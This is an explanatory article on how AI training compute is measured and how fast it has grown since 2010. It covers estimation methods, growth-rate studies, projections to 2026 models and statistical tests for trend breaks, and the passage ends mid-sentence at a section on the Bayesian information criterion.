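# The growth of AI training compute, its link to the commercial value of models, and what a change of slope would mean for forecasts

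## What is training compute, and how is its growth measured?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers track it more closely than almost any other input to AI because models trained with more of it have generally performed better, and because outsiders can often estimate it from public facts, unlike the quality of a developer's ideas. Since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has grown about fivefold a year. Many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability assume that this trend will continue. Their reliability depends on what keeps the growth rate steady, whether revenue from models has changed it, and how long developers can sustain it.

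Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measure the amount of computation done. The similar-looking unit FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

### Two ways of estimating it

Most published figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models going back to 1950. When a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that number. Usually the developer doesn't report it, and it has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes two main methods.

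One method counts the operations. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so this "forward pass" costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, as Epoch AI explains in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, because the computer has to calculate two sets of gradients at each layer of the network, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs. Two plus four makes six:

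training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI used in its 2024 study of compute growth.

The rule is only approximate. For the original Transformer of 2017, the network design from which today's language models descend, Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rule multiplies six by the model's 213 million parameters and by the 7.5 billion tokens it processed, which gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 40 per cent more. Most of the excess comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which hold many parameters but need no arithmetic. Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network.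 For these models, the rule includes only the parameters that each token uses.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI illustrates the hardware method with ImageGPT, an image model whose training OpenAI reported as equivalent to one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. A V100 performs at most 125 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds, by 125 × 10¹² and by an assumed utilisation of 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

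Both methods count all operations equally. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double its FLOP with the same chips in the same time. Epoch AI does not adjust for this, so some growth in the series may come from lower-precision arithmetic.

### Growth on a logarithmic scale

Growth by a constant factor each year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude (OOM). The slope of the line is the growth rate. Growth by a factor of *m* a year is a slope of log₁₀ *m* OOM a year, and dividing 3.6 by the slope gives the doubling time in months. For example, fivefold growth a year is 0.70 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the growth of frontier language models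 in all three forms.

Two models are enough to estimate a rough slope. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times GPT-3's figure. That is an increase of 1.82 OOM in 2.8 years, or 0.65 OOM a year, which means compute grew 4.5 times a year. A different pair of models would give a different slope, so researchers fit a line through many models. Small differences in slope compound over time, so that after six years, growth of four times a year multiplies compute by about 4,100, while growth of five times a year multiplies it by about 15,600.

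### Four quantities called "compute"

A good deal of confusion about AI growth comes from sliding between four quantities that grow at different rates.

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a single model, whereas a company's total compute is the capacity of all the chips it can use at a given moment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) expresses this capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it in 8-bit operations per second, at 1,979 trillion per chip. It estimates that OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the later figure. Compute spending is a separate measure, and Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's was tripling each year.

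The other two quantities are worldwide totals. One is the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter, which has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The other is the installed stock, the computing power of all the AI chips available for use. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The stock is the sum of past sales minus chips no longer in service, so it still reflects the 2023 surge. If sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth would gradually slow towards the same rate.

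| Quantity | Yearly multiple | OOM a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run (frontier language models, since 2020) | 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| One company's capacity (OpenAI, during 2025) | 4.5 | 0.66 | 5.5 months |
| Compute sold worldwide per quarter (since 2024) | 2.5 | 0.40 | 9 months |
| World's installed stock (since 2022) | 3.3 | 0.52 | 7 months |

These quantities differ in size as well as in growth rate. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The training run behind a released model uses only part of a company's compute. Developers also run many experiments before they commit to a long run, which Josh You described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI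 models gone?* as "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments". They also need chips to serve users, which is called inference.

At 16-bit precision (half the 8-bit speed) and 30 per cent utilisation, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. That is more than the largest training run with a current estimate needed in total. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) makes a similar comparison for a single site, and its title gives the result for one month. A developer could therefore enlarge its largest run for a while without buying more chips, by moving capacity from other work. It could also expand its fleet several times over without enlarging its largest run.

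### From compute to capability

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills taught in this second stage. Applying the rule of six to pretraining text alone omits the compute used for reinforcement learning, so the more compute a developer uses in that stage, the further the estimate falls below the total.

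Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over a long text. The loss is the logarithm of another measure, perplexity. If a model has a perplexity of 8, its uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treating the two measures as equivalent. Both OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves for their models in late 2026.

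A scaling law is a regular relation between loss and the resources that go into training. For compute *C* it commonly has the form

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

where *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent *b* is small. If it were 0.05, ten times more compute would remove about 11 per cent of the reducible loss, and the next factor of ten would remove 11 per cent of what remained. Steady progress on this measure thus takes exponential growth in compute, which is the main reason for thinking about compute in orders of magnitude at all. The law relates compute to loss. How loss relates to the things people want from a model is a separate matter.

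The constants also apply only to a particular training method, and methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given performance. If a new method reaches last year's loss with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. With last year as the reference, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP using the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁶. FLOP can in principle be counted, but effective compute also depends on the reference date and the test of performance, since a method may save a lot of compute on one task and little on another.

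### Which models count, and how good the figures are

The growth rate of training compute is measured over a chosen set of models. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart built on Epoch AI's database, a model currently counts as notable if it improved on the best known results, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically or cost more than one million dollars to train. Epoch AI's 2024 study listed no cost criterion. Models can now be included because they were expensive, and expensive models nearly always used a lot of compute, so fits made under the old and new criteria are not strictly comparable.

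Frontier models are a narrower group, limited to those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. The *Trends in AI* dashboard uses the top five instead. The choice of cut-off seems to matter little, since in 2024 Epoch AI tried every cut-off from one to twenty and found the growth rates fairly stable.

The quality of the individual estimates is a bigger worry. Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three labels, which show how wide its 90 per cent confidence interval is. The interval extends a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, a factor of 10 for "likely" ones and a factor of 31 for "speculative" ones. When frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 about seventeen months, and a factor of 31 more than two years.

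If errors of this size are independent, they partly cancel across many models, so they distort a slope less than any single point. Errors that drift in one direction do not cancel. If estimates for leading models were right on average in 2023 but three times too high by 2026, the fitted slope would rise by about 0.16 OOM a year, and true growth of five times a year would look like about seven. Such a drift is a real possibility because the leading laboratories now disclose so little. About half of the models Epoch AI lists as notable have no compute figure, as Our World in Data noted in December 2026, and many of those are the newest leading models.

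Epoch AI estimates the compute of those models from limited evidence. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on company remarks that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Sometimes it infers a model's compute from benchmark scores, by comparing the model with others that scored similarly and whose compute is known. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but it overestimates the compute of a model that scores well because of a better training recipe. Epoch AI advises excluding such estimates from any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute.

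In December 2026, outsiders got a rare chance to check their guesses about training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, replied that he had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series, counting only the initial training. He lowered his guess, and had to change his assumptions about the models' size and number format to keep the rest of his calculations consistent.

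OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest current estimate of training compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some 3,000 times GPT-3's. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI has not disclosed the model's parameter count, so nobody outside the company can check the estimate with the rule of six. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic's statement covered most but not all of its 2026 models, so one of the others could be larger.

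## How fast has training compute grown?

Since about 2010, the training compute of leading AI models has grown by a factor of four to five a year, compared with about 50 per cent a year in the half century before. Between 2018 and 2022, before settling on these rates, researchers published doubling times ranging from 3.4 months to more than two years for periods only a few years apart, mostly because they sampled different models.

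### The first measurements

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew more than tenfold a year. Later studies set out to check this rate, which came from a line fitted to 15 systems. The systems were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate their compute. By OpenAI's estimates, AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind trained to play Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition competition in 2012. That is about 18 doublings in 61 months, the same rate as in the full sample.

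Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. From 2012 to 2014, most of the systems ran on one to eight graphics processors (GPUs). From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100, and after that new training methods let developers spread the work over many more. Amodei and Hernandez warned against being confident that the trend would stop soon.

In 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues published an addendum to the same post that added systems going back to 1959. They found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. This roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For the older systems, OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right. Still, the booms and busts in AI funding are barely visible in the data.

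Lyzhov (2021) then claimed, in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, that the growth had stopped. Lyzhov added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Returning to OpenAI's trend line would have required a model trained with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

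### Three eras

The next year, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered a much larger sample of 123 systems released between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to involve learning, report experimental results, advance the state of the art, and meet notability criteria much like those of Epoch AI's later database. The researchers judged notability themselves for models from 2020 onward, which had not had time to gather citations.

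"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" divides the history of training compute into three eras. In the first, before deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law. The second began around 2010, when growth sped up. The third began in late 2015, when a separate group of models appeared, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as models on the existing trend.

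| Group of models | Number | Yearly multiple | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 1.5 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 months |
| Regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 4.3 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
| Large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 2.3 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |

Sevilla and colleagues got the intervals by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the data and refitting the line to each. Each time, they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two to allow for errors in the estimates.

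The jump in growth around 2010 is the most robust of these results. The intervals for the growth rates before and after it are far apart, and starting the deep learning era in 2012, the year of AlexNet, instead of 2010 barely changes the result. Growth after 2010 was also similar across most fields, with compute doubling every 6.0 months for vision models and every 4.8 months for language models. Only game-playing systems showed no consistent trend.

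The evidence for a separate group of large models is much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues first picked the group by eye, then looked for a threshold that reproduced their choice. They settled on including models if the logarithm of their compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. The main problem is the small sample rather than the exact cut-off. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 enlarged the group from 20 models to 32 but only lengthened its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The researchers warned that the slower growth of the large models might just be noise, and said they were not confident in the distinction between the two groups.

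### Why the studies disagreed

Sevilla and colleagues checked whether their data could reproduce OpenAI's result. They cut their sample to the 31 models released between AlexNet and AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program of December 2017, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, very close to OpenAI's 3.4. The two analyses differ in the period they cover and in whether they fit the very large models together with the rest.

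An odd result in this check shows how much a few models can change a fitted line. The doubling time was 4.5 months for the 62 models released after AlphaZero, but 5.7 months for both periods together, which is longer than in either period alone. This is possible because the two lines don't meet. The first reaches about 10²¹ FLOP at the end of 2017, and the second starts about 20 times lower. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind's huge game-playing systems, which arrived near the end of the first period, made its line steeper, since ordinary models did not suddenly shrink.

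Lyzhov's stall has the same cause. Comparing the largest model of 2017 with the largest of 2020 uses only two points, and the first was an extraordinary project. The slowdown after AlphaZero appears only among the large-scale models, where the doubling time of training compute rose from 3.0 months to 8.7. Among the regular-scale models, it went from 4.5 months to 4.2.

Sevilla and colleagues considered a simpler interpretation, a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017. They preferred two trends, partly because the single trend had failed to predict what came next, and partly because the large projects seemed to reflect an abrupt change in how much companies were willing to spend. The choice matters less for forecasts now, since language models have long since replaced game-playing systems at the frontier.

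A later Epoch AI chart, with data up to September 2025, lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is some 300 times less than the figure Lyzhov's comparison implies, and it conflicts with Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, which had AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI noted in its 2024 study that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to generate data, and the lower figure may leave this out.

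With the lower figure, GPT-3 used nearly 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so there is no stall between them. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase becomes about 1,400-fold. But OpenAI's growth rate doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero alone. On the same chart, the largest model before 2018 is GNMT, a translation system that Google published in September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. From AlexNet to GNMT, compute doubled every 3.5 months. From GNMT to GPT-3, growth slowed to a doubling about every 8 months, or 2.9 times a year, but it didn't stall.

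Even this check depends on an uncertain estimate. OpenAI's figure for GNMT, which is close to Epoch AI's, includes a factor of about 32 to allow for the much larger dataset used for the production version. Before 2020, the record for training compute at any given time often depends on one model whose compute is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so fits through many models are safer to rely on.

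### The record since 2020

Epoch AI's 2024 study had three times as many compute estimates as the 2022 paper. It found that the training compute of all notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year over the same period, though there is evidence that this growth slowed around 2018. The compute of the ten largest language models grew by a factor of 5.0 a year from mid-2020.

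Training compute for individual companies' top models grew at similar rates. It rose about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold at Meta, though these estimates have wide uncertainty intervals. Growth was much faster across all notable language models since 2017, including small ones, at 9.5 times a year. Epoch AI attributed this to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field.

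The study also shows that growth estimates from short periods are very uncertain. Between February 2022 and May 2024, the training compute of notable models grew an estimated 4.4 times a year, in line with the earlier trend, but the interval around that estimate runs from 1.5 to 11.8. Two years of data were therefore not enough to tell whether growth had nearly stalled or was as fast as the tenfold annual pace OpenAI had reported earlier.

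Epoch AI later fitted a line to 428 notable models released from 2010 to September 2025 and found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.7 a year, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The line accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Much of the remaining variation arises because notable models released around the same time differ enormously in training compute. In July 2025, for example, xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, which was trained with an estimated 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

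Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to the dashboard Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of four to six for the annual growth factor. The dashboard also shows a total increase of about 10,000-fold since 2020 among the five largest models at each date, which would take 5.7 years at a steady fivefold pace.

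### Projecting forward from GPT-3

A trend is more useful if it predicts the compute of models outside the data used to fit it. Epoch AI ran a version of this test in 2024. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming growth of four to five times a year, it calculated that the largest model would use 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 was released and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when Google's Gemini Ultra was released. Its estimates of the two models' actual training compute were 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both within the calculated ranges.

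This test was easier than a real forecast, because the assumed growth rates came partly from models released after GPT-3. Using only models released before June 2020, Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models. Those rates predict between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model released when GPT-4 was. Extended to September 2026, they predict between 5 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a more than hundredfold range. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is near the bottom of that range.

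The table extends the projection from GPT-3, published in May 2020 and trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, to the largest models released since. Its amounts are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Release | Estimate | Projection at 4× a year | Projection at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 35 | 22 | 62 |
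| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 21 | 23 | 65 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 | 37 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 94 | 190 | 790 |

Fourfold annual growth fits the estimates well up to the middle of 2025. Fivefold annual growth overshoots them every time, by a growing margin. GPT-4 reached three quarters of the fivefold projection, Grok 4 less than half, and GPT-6 Astra about an eighth. Training compute grew by an average factor of 3.6 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. The highest estimate of training compute less than doubled in the fourteen months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

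The dates when models first passed each power of ten in training compute suggest a similar growth rate. On Epoch AI's chart, the first model above 10²³ FLOP was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II, in October 2019. Google's FLAN passed 10²⁴ in September 2021, GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ in March 2023 and Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ in February 2025. The gaps are 22, 18 and 23 months. Fivefold annual growth would produce a tenfold increase every 17 months, and fourfold growth every 20. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates a similar rate from hardware. It compares the chips behind GPT-4 with the much larger cluster due at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and estimates that the total speed of a frontier training system grows by a factor of about 3.55 a year.

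The dashboard reports faster growth, fivefold, mostly because its trend starts well below GPT-3, which used far more compute than other language models of the time. Ten thousand times GPT-3's compute would be 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times the highest current estimate for any model, so the trend must start lower. In early 2020, the five largest language models on Epoch AI's chart just before GPT-3 ranged from 1.6 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Their geometric mean was about 3 × 10²², a tenth of GPT-3's compute. Fivefold growth from that mean reaches about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026, in line with the highest current estimates.

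Training compute for the group of leading models has grown about fivefold a year, partly because other models closed the gap that GPT-3 had opened. Compute for the largest known model has grown more slowly, at about 3.6 to 4 times a year. A forecaster who starts from the largest known model and multiplies its compute by five each year will therefore probably predict too much.

GPT-6 Astra's shortfall is limited evidence because it is one model, and outsiders estimated its compute without knowing its size. Such estimates can change. An earlier table, *Compute-intensive models*, listed Grok 3 at 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third above the present figure. Still, GPT-6 Astra's true compute would have to be more than eight times the estimate to reach the fivefold projection from GPT-3, though only about twice the estimate to reach the fourfold one.

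### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

The clearest break in the pattern came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI had previously used roughly 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of GPT, and continuing this would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5.

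Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New techniques for training models to reason step by step then made extra post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI roughly estimated that these techniques could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. On that estimate, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result.

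According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it didn't have enough time. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments and carefully built training tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding. It was also short of chips. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would have used about half of them for three months.

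Although GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI thought it likely that GPT-5 took more compute to develop once experiments are included. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5 is one example of how the best models are no longer always the largest. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Fivefold annual growth would have meant a factor of 56. Some models used far more compute, but they weren't always better. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than most of its rivals without clearly beating them on benchmarks. A trend line through the largest models is therefore a less reliable guide to the compute behind the most capable ones than it was in 2020, when GPT-3 was both.

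Epoch AI expected this to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total. After that, developers could keep scaling it only by enlarging the whole training run. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and on current estimates GPT-6 Astra used about 4.5 times as much. You guessed in Transformer that no new pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. No model has a listed estimate that high yet, though 10²⁷ FLOP is well within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra's estimate.

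Some outsiders think a developer has already passed that mark. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov puts the largest pretraining run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and thinks the model is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. He derived the same number from AI companies' computing capacity in late 2025, in a discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*. A site drawing 300 megawatts could hold about 200,000 H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision. Running them for three months at 40 per cent utilisation gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

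This calculation shows what a company could have done, so it is weaker evidence than an estimate based on a particular model. Anthropic later said that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a reason for caution, though "most" allows for an exception. If Nesov is right about Mythos 5, the record for 2026 is almost exactly what fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would give by May of that year, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Fivefold growth would give 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well above even his estimate.

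## How can a lasting change of slope be told from a jump, a catch-up or noise?

The trend in training compute can bend for several reasons, and only some of them should change a forecast. Statistical tests show how unlikely a bend would be if growth had been steady. They don't identify its cause, and they have little power to detect a change in the last two or three years of data, which matter most for forecasting.

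### Five patterns that look alike

A level shift is a one-time jump after which the old slope resumes. If developers double the length of their training runs once, compute doubles and then grows as before. A kink is a lasting change of slope with no jump. If growth rises from five to eight times a year, compute reaches 1.6 times the old trend after one year and 4.1 times after three. A fourfold level shift would look much the same in year three. By year six, though, compute would be 17 times the old trend after the kink, but still only four times after the level shift.

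In a smooth acceleration, growth speeds up a little every year, so no single date marks the change. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity itself and the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI raised the possibility of smooth acceleration in 2024, because compute grew much more slowly before 2010 than after. Fitting a kink to a smoothly accelerating series still produces a break date, even though growth did not change abruptly on that date.

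The average can also rise because a new group of models joins the sample. Suppose ordinary models grow fivefold a year, and a second group grows just as fast but uses 100 times as much compute. If the second group's share of the sample rises from zero to a third over three years, the fitted slope rises by about 0.22 OOM a year. Growth then appears to be 8.3-fold a year, although neither group has sped up. The large projects that Sevilla and colleagues separated out from late 2015 could steepen any line fitted to all models at once in this way.

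A catch-up happens when a field starts far below the frontier and grows faster than the frontier until it reaches it. A field that starts with a tenth of the frontier's compute and grows tenfold a year, while the frontier grows fivefold, catches up after 3.3 years. Its growth then has to slow, because few developers can afford to go far beyond the frontier. Reinforcement learning may be a recent example. According to Epoch AI, laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic expected in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up this stage of training at the current rate for only one or two more years before it strained their computing infrastructure.

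Noise can look like any of these patterns, and some of it comes from how models are dated. In Filan's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a podcast interview with Epoch AI's director, Sevilla said that Epoch AI dates a model by its public release because outsiders often don't know when training began. If the frontier grows fivefold a year and a company holds a model back for six months, the model's point falls 0.35 orders of magnitude lower relative to the trend than it would have without the delay.

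### Trend breaks and regime changes

A trend break is a change in the level or slope of a fitted line at some date, whatever its cause. A regime change is a change in the process that produces growth, such as who pays for training or what limits the size of a run. Either can happen without the other. A new group of models can break the trend even if no developer changes what it does. If chips stopped getting cheaper and investors paid the difference, the line would stay straight until the investors ran out of money.

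Authors use terms such as "break" and "regime" differently. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) treats "break-point" and "change-point" as synonyms and calls each stretch between two breaks a regime, without any claim about causes. Hansen (1992) puts "regime shifts" in quotation marks when describing economists who let a slope change partway through their data. Sevilla and colleagues wrote of two "trend regimes", before and after deep learning. A "new regime" in a paper may therefore mean only a new slope.

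### Testing for a break

A line that can break at date *T* has the equation

log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *D* × [*j* + *g* × (*t* − *T*)] + *e*

where *C* is a model's training compute, *t* is its release date and *e* is its distance from the line. *D* is zero before *T* and one afterwards. The old slope is *b*, the jump is *j* and the change of slope is *g*. In a pure level shift *g* is zero, and in a pure kink *j* is zero.

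The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, is for a date the analyst knows in advance. The analyst fits one straight line to all the data and adds up the squared errors, *S*₀. Then the analyst lets the line break at *T* and adds them up again, *S*₁. A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the question is whether it fits better than two extra coefficients would by luck:

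*F* = [(*S*₀ − *S*₁) ÷ *k*] ÷ [*S*₁ ÷ (*n* − *m*)]

Here *n* is the number of models, *k* is the number of coefficients the break adds (two in this case), and *m* is the total number of coefficients in the broken line (four in this case). A large *F* is evidence of a break, but Boldea and Hall warn that the change may have happened at a different date from the one the analyst tested.

The test produces too many false alarms when the analyst chooses the break date by looking at the chart. Noise always makes some date look more like a break than the others, and picking that date selects for a large *F*. Twenty independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false alarm 64 per cent of the time. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still serious. Hansen gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists link it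 to slower growth because growth slowed afterwards, so a conventional test on the same data can't show whether the shock had an effect. The same problem arises when someone notices a steeper line after 2022 and then picks the release of ChatGPT as the break date.

In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic at every candidate date and keeping the largest value. It was hard to work out how large that maximum would be under steady growth. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) credits Donald Andrews with finding the general answer in 1993. To indicate a break, the maximum must be much larger than a statistic calculated for a date fixed in advance.

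Hansen's lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012) apply the method to a model that forecasts US economic growth from quarterly data since 1960. The largest statistic is 27, with seven coefficients free to change. If the date had been chosen in advance, the probability of a value that high without a break would be about 0.03 per cent. Allowing for the search over dates raises the probability to 0.8 per cent, which still looks convincing. But when Hansen uses a bootstrap, a method that simulates many artificial samples, it rises to about 11 per cent, and the apparent break is no longer statistically significant.

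In the bootstrap Boldea and Hall describe, the analyst fits a line with no break, takes each point's distance from it, and multiplies each distance by a random number, for example by flipping signs at random. Adding the distances back to the line gives an artificial sample with realistic scatter and no break. The analyst finds the largest statistic in that sample, repeats this 400 to 1,000 times, and counts how often the artificial samples give a larger statistic than the real data. Boldea and Hall recommend doing this even where published tables exist. Training compute gives a further reason to do so, because the standard tables are designed for explanatory variables without a trend, and the explanatory variable here is time, which has one.

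In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. Their procedure tests the whole sample for a break. If it finds one, it splits the sample there and tests each part for another, continuing until it finds no more. Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1 per cent threshold for each test when allowing up to five breaks.

These tests usually exclude dates in the first and last 15 per cent of the sample, to leave enough data on both sides. With models spread evenly from 2010 to the end of 2026, the tests could not find a break after mid-2024. Hansen notes that this final part of the sample is critical for forecasting.

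A different approach is to score each description of the data and pick the best. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, does this by charging for complexity:

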